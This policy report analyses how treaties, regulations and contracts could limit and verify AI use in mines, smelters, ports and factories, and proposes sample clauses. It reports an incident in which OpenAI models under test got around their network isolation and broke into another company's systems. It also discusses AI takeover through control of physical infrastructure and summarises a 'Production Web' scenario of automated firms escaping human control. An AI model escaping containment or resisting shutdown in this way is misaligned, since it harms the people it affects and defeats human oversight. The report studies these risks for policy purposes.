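# Verifying limits on AI in factories, mines and ports

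## Where AI sits in industry, and what an agreement about it would be

Industrial AI means learned models used in mines, smelters, ports, factories and their suppliers. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some of these models drive trucks, while others monitor a furnace for signs of trouble or suggest how much ore to buy next month. An agreement to limit industrial AI would set out what such systems may not do, or may do only under stated conditions, and the parties would need a way to check each other's compliance. Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on data centres and the very large training runs inside them. Far less has been written about smelters or container terminals, and most of the available ideas come from work on computer chips, chemicals, nuclear material and pollution control.

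### From ore to finished machine

In some mines, driverless trucks haul blasted rock to the crusher. *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that haulage is moving from single driverless trucks to coordinated fleets. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy equipment, and TIER IV, a Tokyo developer of self-driving software, are working on one such system for quarries and civil engineering sites. According to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems*, the companies plan for the trucks to load, haul and dump on live sites, with a separate system coordinating traffic and machine movements across each site. They have not yet disclosed test data or trial locations.

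The ore goes from the crusher to a plant that concentrates it and then to a smelter, where a furnace separates out the metal. Sensors there measure temperatures, pressures and gas flows, and a model trained on past readings can predict that a fan is about to fail. Ships carry the metal onward, and port software plans where and when each load goes.

Other robots do part of the work at the plant that builds the motor and at the one that assembles the finished robot. The International Federation of Robotics' *top 5 global robotics trends 2026* describes AI that lets factory robots anticipate failures, plan their paths and allocate resources. BMW and Siemens also use AI before manufacturing starts, for vehicle design and safety simulation, as IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported. All these firms send each other orders, and software can increasingly do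 that office work.

### The Purdue levels

Operational technology means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from the office computing that handles email, payroll and invoices. A controller is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or robots. The usual kind, the programmable logic controller, reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a loop that repeats many times a second.

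The Purdue model, a widely used map of all this equipment, sorts a company's computers into levels, from 0 at the machinery to 5 at head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the fullest official account of where AI fits in the model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies, for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

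| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | None of its own; the devices supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, and remote terminal units that do similar work at outlying equipment | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
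| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Models that search control data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert an operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Software that manages production, and historians, which are databases of past readings | Models that predict which machines need maintenance, or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate systems for planning, purchasing and engineering | Language models and AI agents that streamline business processes; joint analysis of plant and office data |

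According to CISA and its partners, predictive models, which turn readings into a forecast or a category, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant network. The agencies treat AI agents separately, as software that can start actions on its own as well as produce text or predictions. Nothing in the Purdue model prevents a company from giving an agent at level 4 permission to write to a level 2 control system, and such an agent would not fit this division by level.

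The table helps show where a person still decides whether to act on a model's output. At levels 2 and 3, the models in the examples warn, predict or recommend, and an operator or a maintenance crew decides what to do. At level 1, a model that balances loads acts on the equipment directly. The table does not show how common any of these uses is. The agencies describe them as a mix of established and potential applications, and a brewery or a toy factory may differ from a power station.

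The guidance also defines AI too broadly for a treaty. The agencies take their definition from US law, and it covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. They count ladder logic, the rule-by-rule programming that controllers have used for decades, as a form of AI without machine learning, though they aim most of their advice at learned models and agents. A treaty that copied this definition and required human approval would stop almost every automated plant in the world. A workable agreement needs a narrower category, such as embedded AI, meaning a learned model that runs in, or gives instructions to, industrial equipment or the systems that plan its work.

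### How much of it there is

Counts of machines are easier to find than counts of AI systems. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, put the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year. China installed about 354,000 of these, or 59%, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. An agreement that left China out would therefore not cover most of each year's new robots.

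These figures include robots with and without learned models, and a robot that repeats one weld along a path an engineer programmed may have no AI. Humanoid robots get much of the press attention but hardly affect the total. The federation separately estimated that about 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional use last year, some of them for collecting training data, according to *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* on the Bulgarian site Таралеж.

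A driverless haul truck is a clearer case of AI in charge of equipment, but no reliable world total seems to exist. EACON Mining Technology, which converts ordinary trucks, claimed in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) that it had automated over 2,500 trucks across 30 projects. Another supplier, CiDi, reports shipping more than 1,900 trucks, according to Gonzalez's *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (2026). Both figures come from the companies, and adding them would not give the number of trucks at work today because one counts conversions and the other shipments.

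At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Australia, 78 driverless trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to the operator and its supplier (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). The trucks were converted from driver-operated ones, as were the six that EACON put to work without safety drivers at an Australian gold mine in July 2026. Such conversions make autonomous trucks hard to count from sales records, because a mine can convert a truck years after buying it.

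### AI in supply chains, and the supply chain for AI

The use of AI in supply chains, such as a model that runs a smelter or orders its spare parts, is easy to confuse with the supply chain that produces AI. The latter includes the minerals, chip factories, machine tools, power stations and data centres needed to train or run a large model. Governments have so far put far more diplomatic effort into protecting that supply chain than into limiting how AI is used in others.

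The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is a good example. Its ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, an initiative that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure technology supply chains. They are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some coverage counts nine, probably because of a list like the one in NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, which relayed the Financial Times and omits Singapore. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the full text.

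The signatories name sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as things to protect. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and know-how that AI supply chains depend on and whose theft or transfer could give a rival a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, terminals, transport, communications and energy. The signatories also plan five working groups, including one on adopting AI in key sectors, so if anything the declaration encourages more AI in industry. It does not limit what an AI system may do at a plant, and it does not provide for inspections.

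Ports appear in the declaration because an attacker might disrupt or take control of them. The declaration would cover a port that ships chip-making equipment even if people drove every crane there, but it would not cover a cement works run entirely by a learned model unless the cement mattered to chips or data centres. Both kinds of agreement could cover some of the 200 sites in the example below, but the checks would have little in common. Stopping a rival from stealing a chip design requires export controls and good security, while finding out whether a model changed a kiln's temperature by itself requires inspecting the plant's own computers.

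### Treaties, regulations and contracts

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It seldom binds a mining company directly, so each state has to carry it out through domestic rules, called regulations. A state imposes these on the firms in its territory whether or not the firms agree, and its inspectors and courts enforce them.

A commercial contract binds the firms that sign it, such as a smelter and the vendor of its control software. CISA and its partners also cover that relationship in their guidance. A labour contract, or collective agreement, binds a union and one or more employers. It can restrict wages and hours, and also the machines an employer brings in.

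For checking compliance, the practical difference is who already has access. A union's members work at the port every day and will notice if a crane starts running without an operator. Software vendors often have a remote connection to the system they sold, and a national inspector usually has legal authority to enter. A foreign government has no such access, so it must negotiate every visit and every log file in the treaty itself, and the other state will worry about what else the inspectors might see.

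The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration state a common understanding and resolve to set up working groups, so the declaration is none of these four. Talks between the United States and China have also dealt with other matters. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described plans for the two governments to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. It also described an emergency channel for serious incidents, which was not yet working in mid-November. No government appears to have published a draft treaty devoted to industrial AI.

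Any agreement that sets limits raises two separate problems, verification and enforcement. Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to a limit. Enforcement is what others do to a party in breach, or do in advance to make a breach unprofitable. Suppose a smelter's log shows that a model raised a furnace's target temperature at three in the morning without approval. Finding the entry and working out whether it reflects a breach or a faulty clock is verification, while suspending the smelter's export licence is enforcement. Good evidence can have no effect if nobody is willing to act on it, and a harsh penalty deters little if a party doubts that anyone would detect its breach.

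### An invented agreement covering 200 sites

No real treaty exists to examine, so this report uses an invented one. Two states list a total of 200 mines, smelters, ports and robot-parts plants as covered by the agreement. At these declared sites, no AI system may change equipment settings, or place orders above a set value, without recorded human approval. Recorded human approval means a named person's decision to allow the action, which the site stores before the action happens.

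The ban on unapproved changes to equipment applies mainly at Purdue levels 1 and 2, on controllers and the systems that supervise them. The ban on unapproved orders applies at levels 4 and 5, on business software that may run at a head office hundreds of kilometres away, so an inspector in the control room would learn almost nothing about purchasing.

Models may still forecast, warn and recommend. The uses that CISA and its partners give as examples for levels 2 and 3 could continue unchanged, because a person acts on the model's output. A level 1 model that balances loads by changing settings itself would need either approval for each change or an exemption.

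The two states take a "setting" to mean a stored value that governs how a machine runs, such as a furnace's target temperature, a pressure limit or a truck's top speed. If the word also covered every turn of the wheel, the agreement would ban driverless haulage, which neither state intends. Under this definition, a truck may steer itself, but no model may raise its top speed unless a named person has agreed. A dispatch system could still send forty trucks to a different part of the pit, which would change what the mine produces that day without altering a setting on any truck. The two states would have to decide whether that needs approval as well.

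## Why some would limit AI in industry, and why others would not

People who want limits on industrial AI have four main reasons. AI could cause accidents, make a country's plants depend on foreign suppliers, put people out of work, and lead to people losing control over physical production altogether. The last is the most speculative, but it has the most developed argument behind it.

### Accidents, foreign suppliers and jobs

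A bad furnace setting is more serious than a bad forecast of ore prices because it can injure people, not just cost a smelter money. A model trained on past readings may also do badly in conditions missing from those readings, such as a new type of ore or a half-broken sensor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards and no plant was at risk, but an agent that goes beyond its assigned task would be more dangerous if it could write to a furnace's controller.

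The second reason is that a plant that buys its AI from abroad needs the vendor for updates and repairs, and the vendor's government can cut the plant off. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) notes that the United States temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, days after its release. The controls were a response to the model's skill at hacking. Few plants could have come to rely on a model that new, but a similar control on an older one might suddenly leave a foreign smelter without the AI that plans its maintenance.

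The third reason is jobs, which dockworkers have already raised in contract talks. US manufacturers paid $1.14 trillion in wages and salaries in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* (2026). That is the pay at stake in one sector of one country, and also a measure of how much employers could save. Job losses might not come at first. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks a rush to build robots could draw more people into factories while the boom lasted.

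### Whether AI can direct the work and robots can do it

The argument about losing control over production has four premises: AI can direct physical work, robots can replace workers, automated plants can build more automated plants, and whoever controls those plants gains decisive power. Davidson and Hadshar set out much of this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

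Davidson and Hadshar begin with human workers. People would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system would use the data to advise them in real time and to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect output to double from bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best, and to triple from running ordinary firms as well as top ones. They expect it to double again as office workers move into manual jobs, because AI would by then be doing their old work. The three gains multiply to 12, which they round down to about ten times today's physical output.

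The evidence for a tenfold gain is thin. A top firm may owe part of its lead to better staff, in which case the multiplication counts the same gain twice. It may also own better machines, which advice cannot supply to its competitors. And twice as many workers will not make twice as much steel without more furnaces and ore. Davidson and Hadshar call their piece a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods. But the first premise requires only that AI can direct physical work, not that it brings a tenfold gain, and software that coordinates fleets of mine trucks already does a narrow version of that work.

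For the second premise, Binder argues that control, more than hardware, has held robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. People have also used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled work under competent control. Binder expects that AGI, which he defines as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, could provide that control. He does not think current systems are close to AGI. He gives folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what robots can now do with their hands.

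The savings would be large if he is right. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night. Binder puts the current price of a humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). At $200,000, the robot would take about nine months to pay for itself. Both estimates hold only if the robot keeps pace with a person and almost never stops for repairs. If such a robot were already on sale, firms would probably have bought far more than the roughly 7,000 humanoids they bought last year for industrial and professional use.

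### How fast factories could build factories

Nobody in this debate needs a single robot to build a copy of itself. The third premise is about many factories that make parts for machines that make other machines, until the whole group can produce everything in it. Forethought estimates the speed by asking how long US manufacturers would need to produce as much value as all their buildings and equipment are worth:

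doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

Value added is what a factory's output is worth after subtracting the materials and services it bought. Davidson and Hadshar give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, a ratio of about 2.1 years. Both amounts should be in trillions, and a summary table in the published version has the ratio upside down, which would give half a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts manufacturing value added at $2.668 trillion in 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's data, puts the sector's fixed assets at $5.464 trillion. These figures give a ratio of 2.05 years, so the errors do not affect the result.

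The calculation treats the factories as if they saved up two years of output before using any of it. If each new machine starts work immediately, capital grows exponentially at 2.668 ÷ 5.464, or 0.49 a year, and doubles in about 1.4 years (the natural logarithm of 2, 0.693, divided by 0.49).

Labour costs push the estimate back up. Manufacturers spent $1.254 trillion on their employees in 2022, or 47% of value added, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* (2025). If robots and their computing cost as much as the workers they replaced, only $1.414 trillion would be left for expansion, and doubling would take about 2.7 years. Some value added also goes to replacing worn-out machines. If an illustrative 8% of the capital wore out each year, the estimate before labour costs would rise from 1.4 years to 1.7.

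Forethought allows for labour costs but expects that running factories all night would more than offset them. It also assumes that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to about a year or less. Its second method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot would earn back its cost in five months, but building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, and after several adjustments the estimate is again about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less. The main text puts the first doubling at around a year, while the appendix gives a more cautious "a few years". The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

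Manufacturing cannot double by itself, because it needs ore, electricity, roads and builders. Binder deals with this by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. He adds data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out, and replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. He then looks for the highest rate, g, at which all the industries can grow together:

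x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists every industry's output. Ax is the part that industries use up in production, Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow. Nothing remains for people to consume. With a single industry, free labour and no wear, the formula reduces to Forethought's sum with continuous reinvestment.

Binder runs this on tables from 2017 that cover about 400 industries. In the table below, the first two rows rework Forethought's sum and the other three come from *The AI industrial explosion part 1*.

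| What grows | Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing | Free labour, no wear, all output reinvested | 1.4 years |
| US manufacturing | As above, but robots cost as much as today's workers | 2.7 years |
| Whole automated economy | Plants run every hour of the week; includes wear, building delays, costlier mining, and the price of robots and chips | 9 months |
| Whole automated economy | As above, but plants run only as hard as they could in an emergency | 1.2 years |
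| Whole automated economy | As above, with people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

Two quite different methods give results within a factor of about four of each other, which is reassuring. But both use US government data about the same factories, and both assume full automation, so their agreement is not evidence that full automation will happen.

Binder's figures also describe an economy that, unlike today's, has already reorganised itself around making machines, materials and power plants. In 2023, machinery makers held only 6% of US manufacturing capital, while chemical producers held 28%, according to CEIC. In Binder's model of the changeover, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Other governments would probably notice the construction sites and new power stations well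 before then.

### Who would gain power

If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Binder expects that country to outproduce its rival in every kind of weapon, while needing no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that an economy twice the size of a rival's could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

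This is the weakest of the four premises. A country with more factories does not automatically defeat one with nuclear weapons, and a rival that sees itself falling behind could attack, copy the technology or form alliances before the gap reaches four to one. A smaller advantage might still be enough to coerce a neighbour that has neither nuclear weapons nor allies.

Binder is also concerned about power inside a country. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A government that owned automated mines and factories would need its citizens much less, as is already the case in some states that depend on oil revenue. An AI system might also control the mines and factories itself. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could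 bring a takeover sooner.

*TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell's classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes risks that don't require anyone to seize power. In one of its fictional stories, "The Production Web", managers start by using software to help them make decisions. It works well, so they let it run their staff directly, and soon software and robots can do almost any job. Companies that keep human workers fall behind because they cannot match the prices of automated competitors. The automated companies prefer to deal with each other because fully automated partners close deals faster. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can operate without buying anything from outside the group.

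For years almost everyone benefits. The companies learned their goals, a mixture of profit, size and market share, by imitating human executives. None of these goals protects people once the companies stop needing them as customers or suppliers. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no paper trail a person can follow. By the time the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot easily shut them down.

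Even without a one-year doubling time or a hostile state, the production web could arise if competition kept rewarding firms that remove people and governments kept failing to agree on when to stop. Both conditions are plausible, but the scenario leaves out many constraints on firms. Automated firms would still have shareholders, landlords and tax inspectors, and a government can order a power company to disconnect a factory. Critch and Russell answer that the oil industry has been very hard to regulate even though people built it. That comparison is fair for slow regulation but less convincing for a complete loss of control, since governments have closed many refineries.

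### Possible is not the same as likely

An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes in *part 1* that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. The arithmetic in the third premise therefore gives readers who doubt the first two no reason to change their minds.

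Physical bottlenecks look less serious than one might expect. Mining is only about 1% of US output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow the economy only a little. Doubling the world's stock of equipment would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history, from ore with around 0.37% copper instead of today's 0.5%. That is expensive but feasible, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer, and Binder thinks cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

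Binder's figures already include construction delays, and *The AI industrial explosion part 3* finds that modelling them industry by industry barely changes the result. It is less clear whether chips would limit growth. One reader of part 1 thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be tricky with current technology and could become the main bottleneck, though probably not one that would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that such a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector in his tables.

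People may limit production growth more than copper does. Suppose one task in 20 still needs a human. Binder calculates that production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That works for a task like sweeping floors, but the freed workers would need years of training to repair chip-making machines. Planning permission, safety certification, local opposition and court cases also take time, however many workers are available. A rule requiring recorded human approval would deliberately add another bottleneck.

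### The case against limits

Limits on AI would most directly reduce output. US manufacturers added $2.9 trillion of value in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so a limit that reduced this by 1% would cost about $29 billion a year. If Binder's growth rates are even roughly right, the long-run loss would be much greater. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that full automation could provide it within a decade or so. A limit that delayed this by five years would keep many people poor for five more years. Forethought, which takes the dangers seriously, also lists relief from hunger and disease among the likely benefits.

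Limits can also make work more dangerous. People handle radioactive material remotely so that they don't have to stand next to it, and the same reasoning applies to an unstable pit wall or a tank full of fumes. A ban on driverless haulage would put drivers back in the pit. Even a mild rule can cause harm if it is badly written. A model that detects rising pressure in a vessel should not have to wait for a supervisor's approval to act, so any approval rule needs an exception for moving equipment to a known safe state.

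The hardest objection to answer is that limits will not last. Binder points out that if one US state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state. If the United States gives them up and China does not, China ends up with a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the reward for abandoning the limits would never go away. In more technical work, he calculates that if two countries start at equal size and one reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

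Critch and Russell start from almost the same observation as Binder, that whoever holds back falls behind, but conclude that companies and governments need shared rules. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Binder's argument is very strong against a country limiting itself alone but weaker against an agreement whose members can check on each other. A member that can see its rivals complying has less reason to cheat. How much weaker the argument becomes depends on what members give up by complying. Having a shift manager approve changes to a furnace is a small burden, so few governments would break a treaty to avoid it. Giving up an economy that doubles every two years would be an enormous loss, so a promise to do so would need much better verification and enforcement.

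### Which limit suits which reason

People worried about plant safety would limit a model's individual actions, specifying which settings it may change, by how much, and with whose approval. A national regulator can impose these limits without asking any other country. Those worried about dependence on a foreign vendor would limit the vendor, for instance by specifying who may update a model or switch it off from abroad, and how long the plant must be able to run without it. Most of these terms can be written into a purchase contract. To protect jobs, a union would want to limit the machines an employer brings in, for instance by requiring an operator for every crane, and it can bargain for such limits in a labour contract.

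Losing control over production is a problem of the whole network of plants, so safety rules for each plant would not be enough to prevent it. Every plant in a country could follow every safety rule, with a named person approving each change, while the network doubled every two years. A limit on this growth would have to apply to the connections between plants, for example by forbidding a group of automated plants from supplying itself with everything it needs to expand. Rival countries would have to accept the limit together, which would require a treaty.

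The invented agreement on 200 sites is mostly a safety agreement by this standard. Its rule on large orders comes closest to addressing the fourth reason, since a plant that expands has to buy machines and someone would have to sign for them. But the rule would not stop a manager who wants a second factory, because the manager would sign the order.

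## What a limit could forbid

The hypothetical agreement covering 200 sites limits only who makes decisions, so a model may do almost anything to a furnace once a named person has approved it. Negotiators could also restrict which jobs a model does, who can access it from outside the plant, how much computing power is used to train it, how many robots a site has, or how much of its own machinery a network of plants makes.

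Before relying on any of these limits, a foreign government would want to know whether two engineers who looked at the same plant would reach the same conclusion about compliance, and whether signs of a breach are visible from outside. It would also want to know the breakout time, which is how long a party that complies today would need to gain the forbidden capability after deciding to break the agreement. Finally, it would want to know how much useful work the limit prevents, since parties soon abandon a rule that prevents too much.

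### No learned model in a safety function

A safety function prevents an accident or makes it less harmful. A light curtain in front of a metal press performs one when it cuts the power because a hand has broken the beam. A clause on this might read:

> At a declared site, no learned model may decide whether a safety function acts, or change the conditions under which it acts.

European law comes closest to this limit, but it regulates learned models in safety functions rather than forbidding them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many AI systems that serve as safety components of products as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce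 risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for performance optimisation, automation, convenience or ordinary quality control does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous.

The maker states the intended purpose, so that half of the test is easy to apply but also easy to manipulate. The other half, whether a failure would endanger people, needs engineering judgement. Suppose a company sells a model that adjusts a furnace's burners to save fuel. A bad setting could damage the lining and spill molten metal, but a separate hard-wired trip cuts off the fuel at 1,300 °C whatever the model does. One engineer might conclude that the model can no longer endanger anyone, while another might reply that trips fail too. A treaty annex could avoid most of this argument by listing every trip, interlock and emergency stop at each declared site.

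A separate EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, covers the design and construction of machines sold or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess, including safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" because of machine learning.

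Engineers could easily disagree about what that phrase covers. One might apply it only to a model that keeps learning after installation. The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that a model may also count if training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs, even if its parameters, the numbers that training sets, never change again. Intertek benefits from this broader reading because it sells help with compliance, but the wording does allow that reading.

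Without the Omnibus, a machine with an AI safety component would have come under both the AI Act and the new Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties and required the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products start on the same day. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that works on safety standards, describes the machinery change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, presents it as a reorganisation of duties whose effect depends on what the Commission writes. Unless the Commission finishes early, the new regulation's general safety requirements will apply to machines for about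 18 months before the AI-specific ones do. During that time, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

Standards bodies also expect some AI in safety functions, and IBF Solutions describes a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers methods for using it. But CISA and its partners advise, in voluntary guidance, that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

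Nobody outside a plant can see whether a safety camera contains a learned model. The breakout time depends on the equipment. An engineer could load a model onto a programmable camera in an hour, but a hard-wired relay cannot run one, so the plant would have to replace it first. The limit's main drawback is that it rules out useful protection, such as a camera that recognises a person in the path of a truck. A milder clause could let a model trigger an emergency stop but never delay or cancel one. Even then, negotiators would need to check each case, because stopping a crane with a load in the air can create a new danger.

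### Recorded human approval

The invented agreement already has a limit on authority. In treaty language it might read:

> No learned model may change a setting listed in the annex, or place an order above $50,000, until a named person has approved that change or order and the site has stored the approval.

The closest existing text is again the December 2025 guidance, which recommends limits but no ban. CISA and its partners advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person takes part in the decision. Their reasons are safety and latency, the delay between a reading and the response to it. For a model that only recommends, they suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For a model that acts, they warn that a problem can grow before an operator notices, and they suggest building in points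 where a person has to intervene.

The limit suits slow decisions much better than fast ones. A shift manager can easily approve four changes to a furnace's target temperature. A model that balances electrical loads ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, more than any staff could approve. The invented agreement therefore covers only stored settings and needs an exception for emergencies.

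An administrator could switch off the approval step in about a minute, because the model is already connected to the controller. The parties could lengthen the breakout time by forbidding that connection, so that the model only displays the new value on a screen and an operator types it into the controller. Breaking the limit would then require new wiring or software and some testing. The plant would lose a little time on each change, and operators would occasionally mistype a number.

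### No remote access for the vendor

A limit on connections would matter most to a country that fears a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government. CISA and its partners warn plant owners that a foreign business may have to obey orders from its own government that conflict with the owner's interests. A clause might read:

> No vendor may connect to embedded AI at a declared site from outside the site. Only site staff may install updates or other changes, and each model must be able to run for twelve months without contact with its vendor.

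The last part is necessary because a vendor can switch off a model without connecting to it, for example by refusing to renew a licence that expires after 90 days.

Two engineers would usually agree on whether a connection exists, since they can trace cables and look for modems. They would find it harder to agree about updates. If the vendor supplies a file that nobody at the plant can read and a technician installs it, the vendor has still changed the model. The clause would give the plant control over when an update happens and time to test it, but little control over what the update contains.

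A telecoms company can see from outside that a plant exchanges data with a foreign address, but if the traffic is encrypted, it can't easily tell a remote repair from a routine export of sensor readings. If a vendor has been disconnected, reconnecting it takes minutes.

A ban on vendors' remote access could cause considerable problems. According to CISA and its partners, some industrial devices with built-in AI may need the internet to work. AI systems also need regular updates and patches to stay secure, so a remote mine that had to wait for a technician might run software with a known flaw for months. The agencies favour a compromise in which the plant sends data out but gives the AI system no permanent inbound access. A vendor could then monitor a furnace's readings and give advice by telephone without being able to change anything. No national law appears to forbid vendors' remote access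 to industrial AI outright.

### How many robots, and how much output without workers

A limit on quantity would apply to the amount of automation, whatever software runs it. It suits a union that wants to protect jobs, and a port labour contract already restricts automation. A treaty might say:

> No party may operate more than 20,000 robots at its declared sites, or make more than 30% of any declared site's output without workers.

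A cap on the number of robots would first require the parties to agree on what a robot is. A six-jointed welding arm clearly qualifies, but a conveyor with a sorting arm might not. The cap would also encourage firms to replace each robot with a faster one, so output could double while the count stayed the same.

"Without workers" is even harder to define. Suppose one person in a city office supervises 20 driverless trucks at a mine 1,000 kilometres away. One engineer would count her as a worker, and the other would say nobody works in the pit. The parties could instead require a minimum number of paid hours per tonne, which an auditor can calculate from the payroll. But a firm could then comply by paying people to supervise machines that don't need supervision.

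Imports and sales records give outsiders a rough idea of how many robots a country has, but they would miss converted haul trucks, and satellites can't see robots inside buildings. The breakout time could also be short. China installed roughly 970 industrial robots a day in 2025, so an extra 10,000 would equal about ten days of installations. Fitting them into working production lines would probably take longer, unless the plant had prepared the lines in advance.

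This limit would prevent more useful work than any other. It would restrict a robot that handles toxic dust just as much as one that undercuts workers' wages, and a country that kept to a tight cap would give up much of the growth that makes automation attractive.

### How much a network makes for itself

The worry about losing control over production concerns automated plants that can expand without outsiders. A limit on self-supply would address it by capping this share:

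self-supply share = value of machines and inputs the network makes for itself ÷ value of all machines and inputs it uses

Suppose a network of mines, smelters and robot factories uses $1 billion of machines and inputs in a year and makes $620 million of them itself. Its share is 62%, and it depends on outsiders for the other 38%. At a share of 50%, each dollar the network spends outside supports two dollars of machines and inputs. At 90% it supports ten dollars, and at 100% the network no longer has to buy anything, like the companies in Critch and Russell's production web. A clause might say:

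> No network of automated plants may make more than half of the machines and inputs it uses in a year, measured at market prices.

The words "at market prices" prevent the network from lowering its share by having its plants undercharge each other. If they charged half the normal price, the network's own supplies would appear to be worth $310 million out of a total of $690 million, and the share would fall from 62% to 45% without any physical change. But a part that only one factory makes has no market price, so two accountants could value it quite differently.

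The parties would also have to decide which plants belong to the network. Common ownership is a poor test because a group of firms could split into separate companies that buy only from each other. A better test might be where each plant's purchases come from over several years. The clause would also need to define an automated plant, because an old-fashioned steelmaker with its own mine, coke ovens and power station could exceed 50% without posing a threat.

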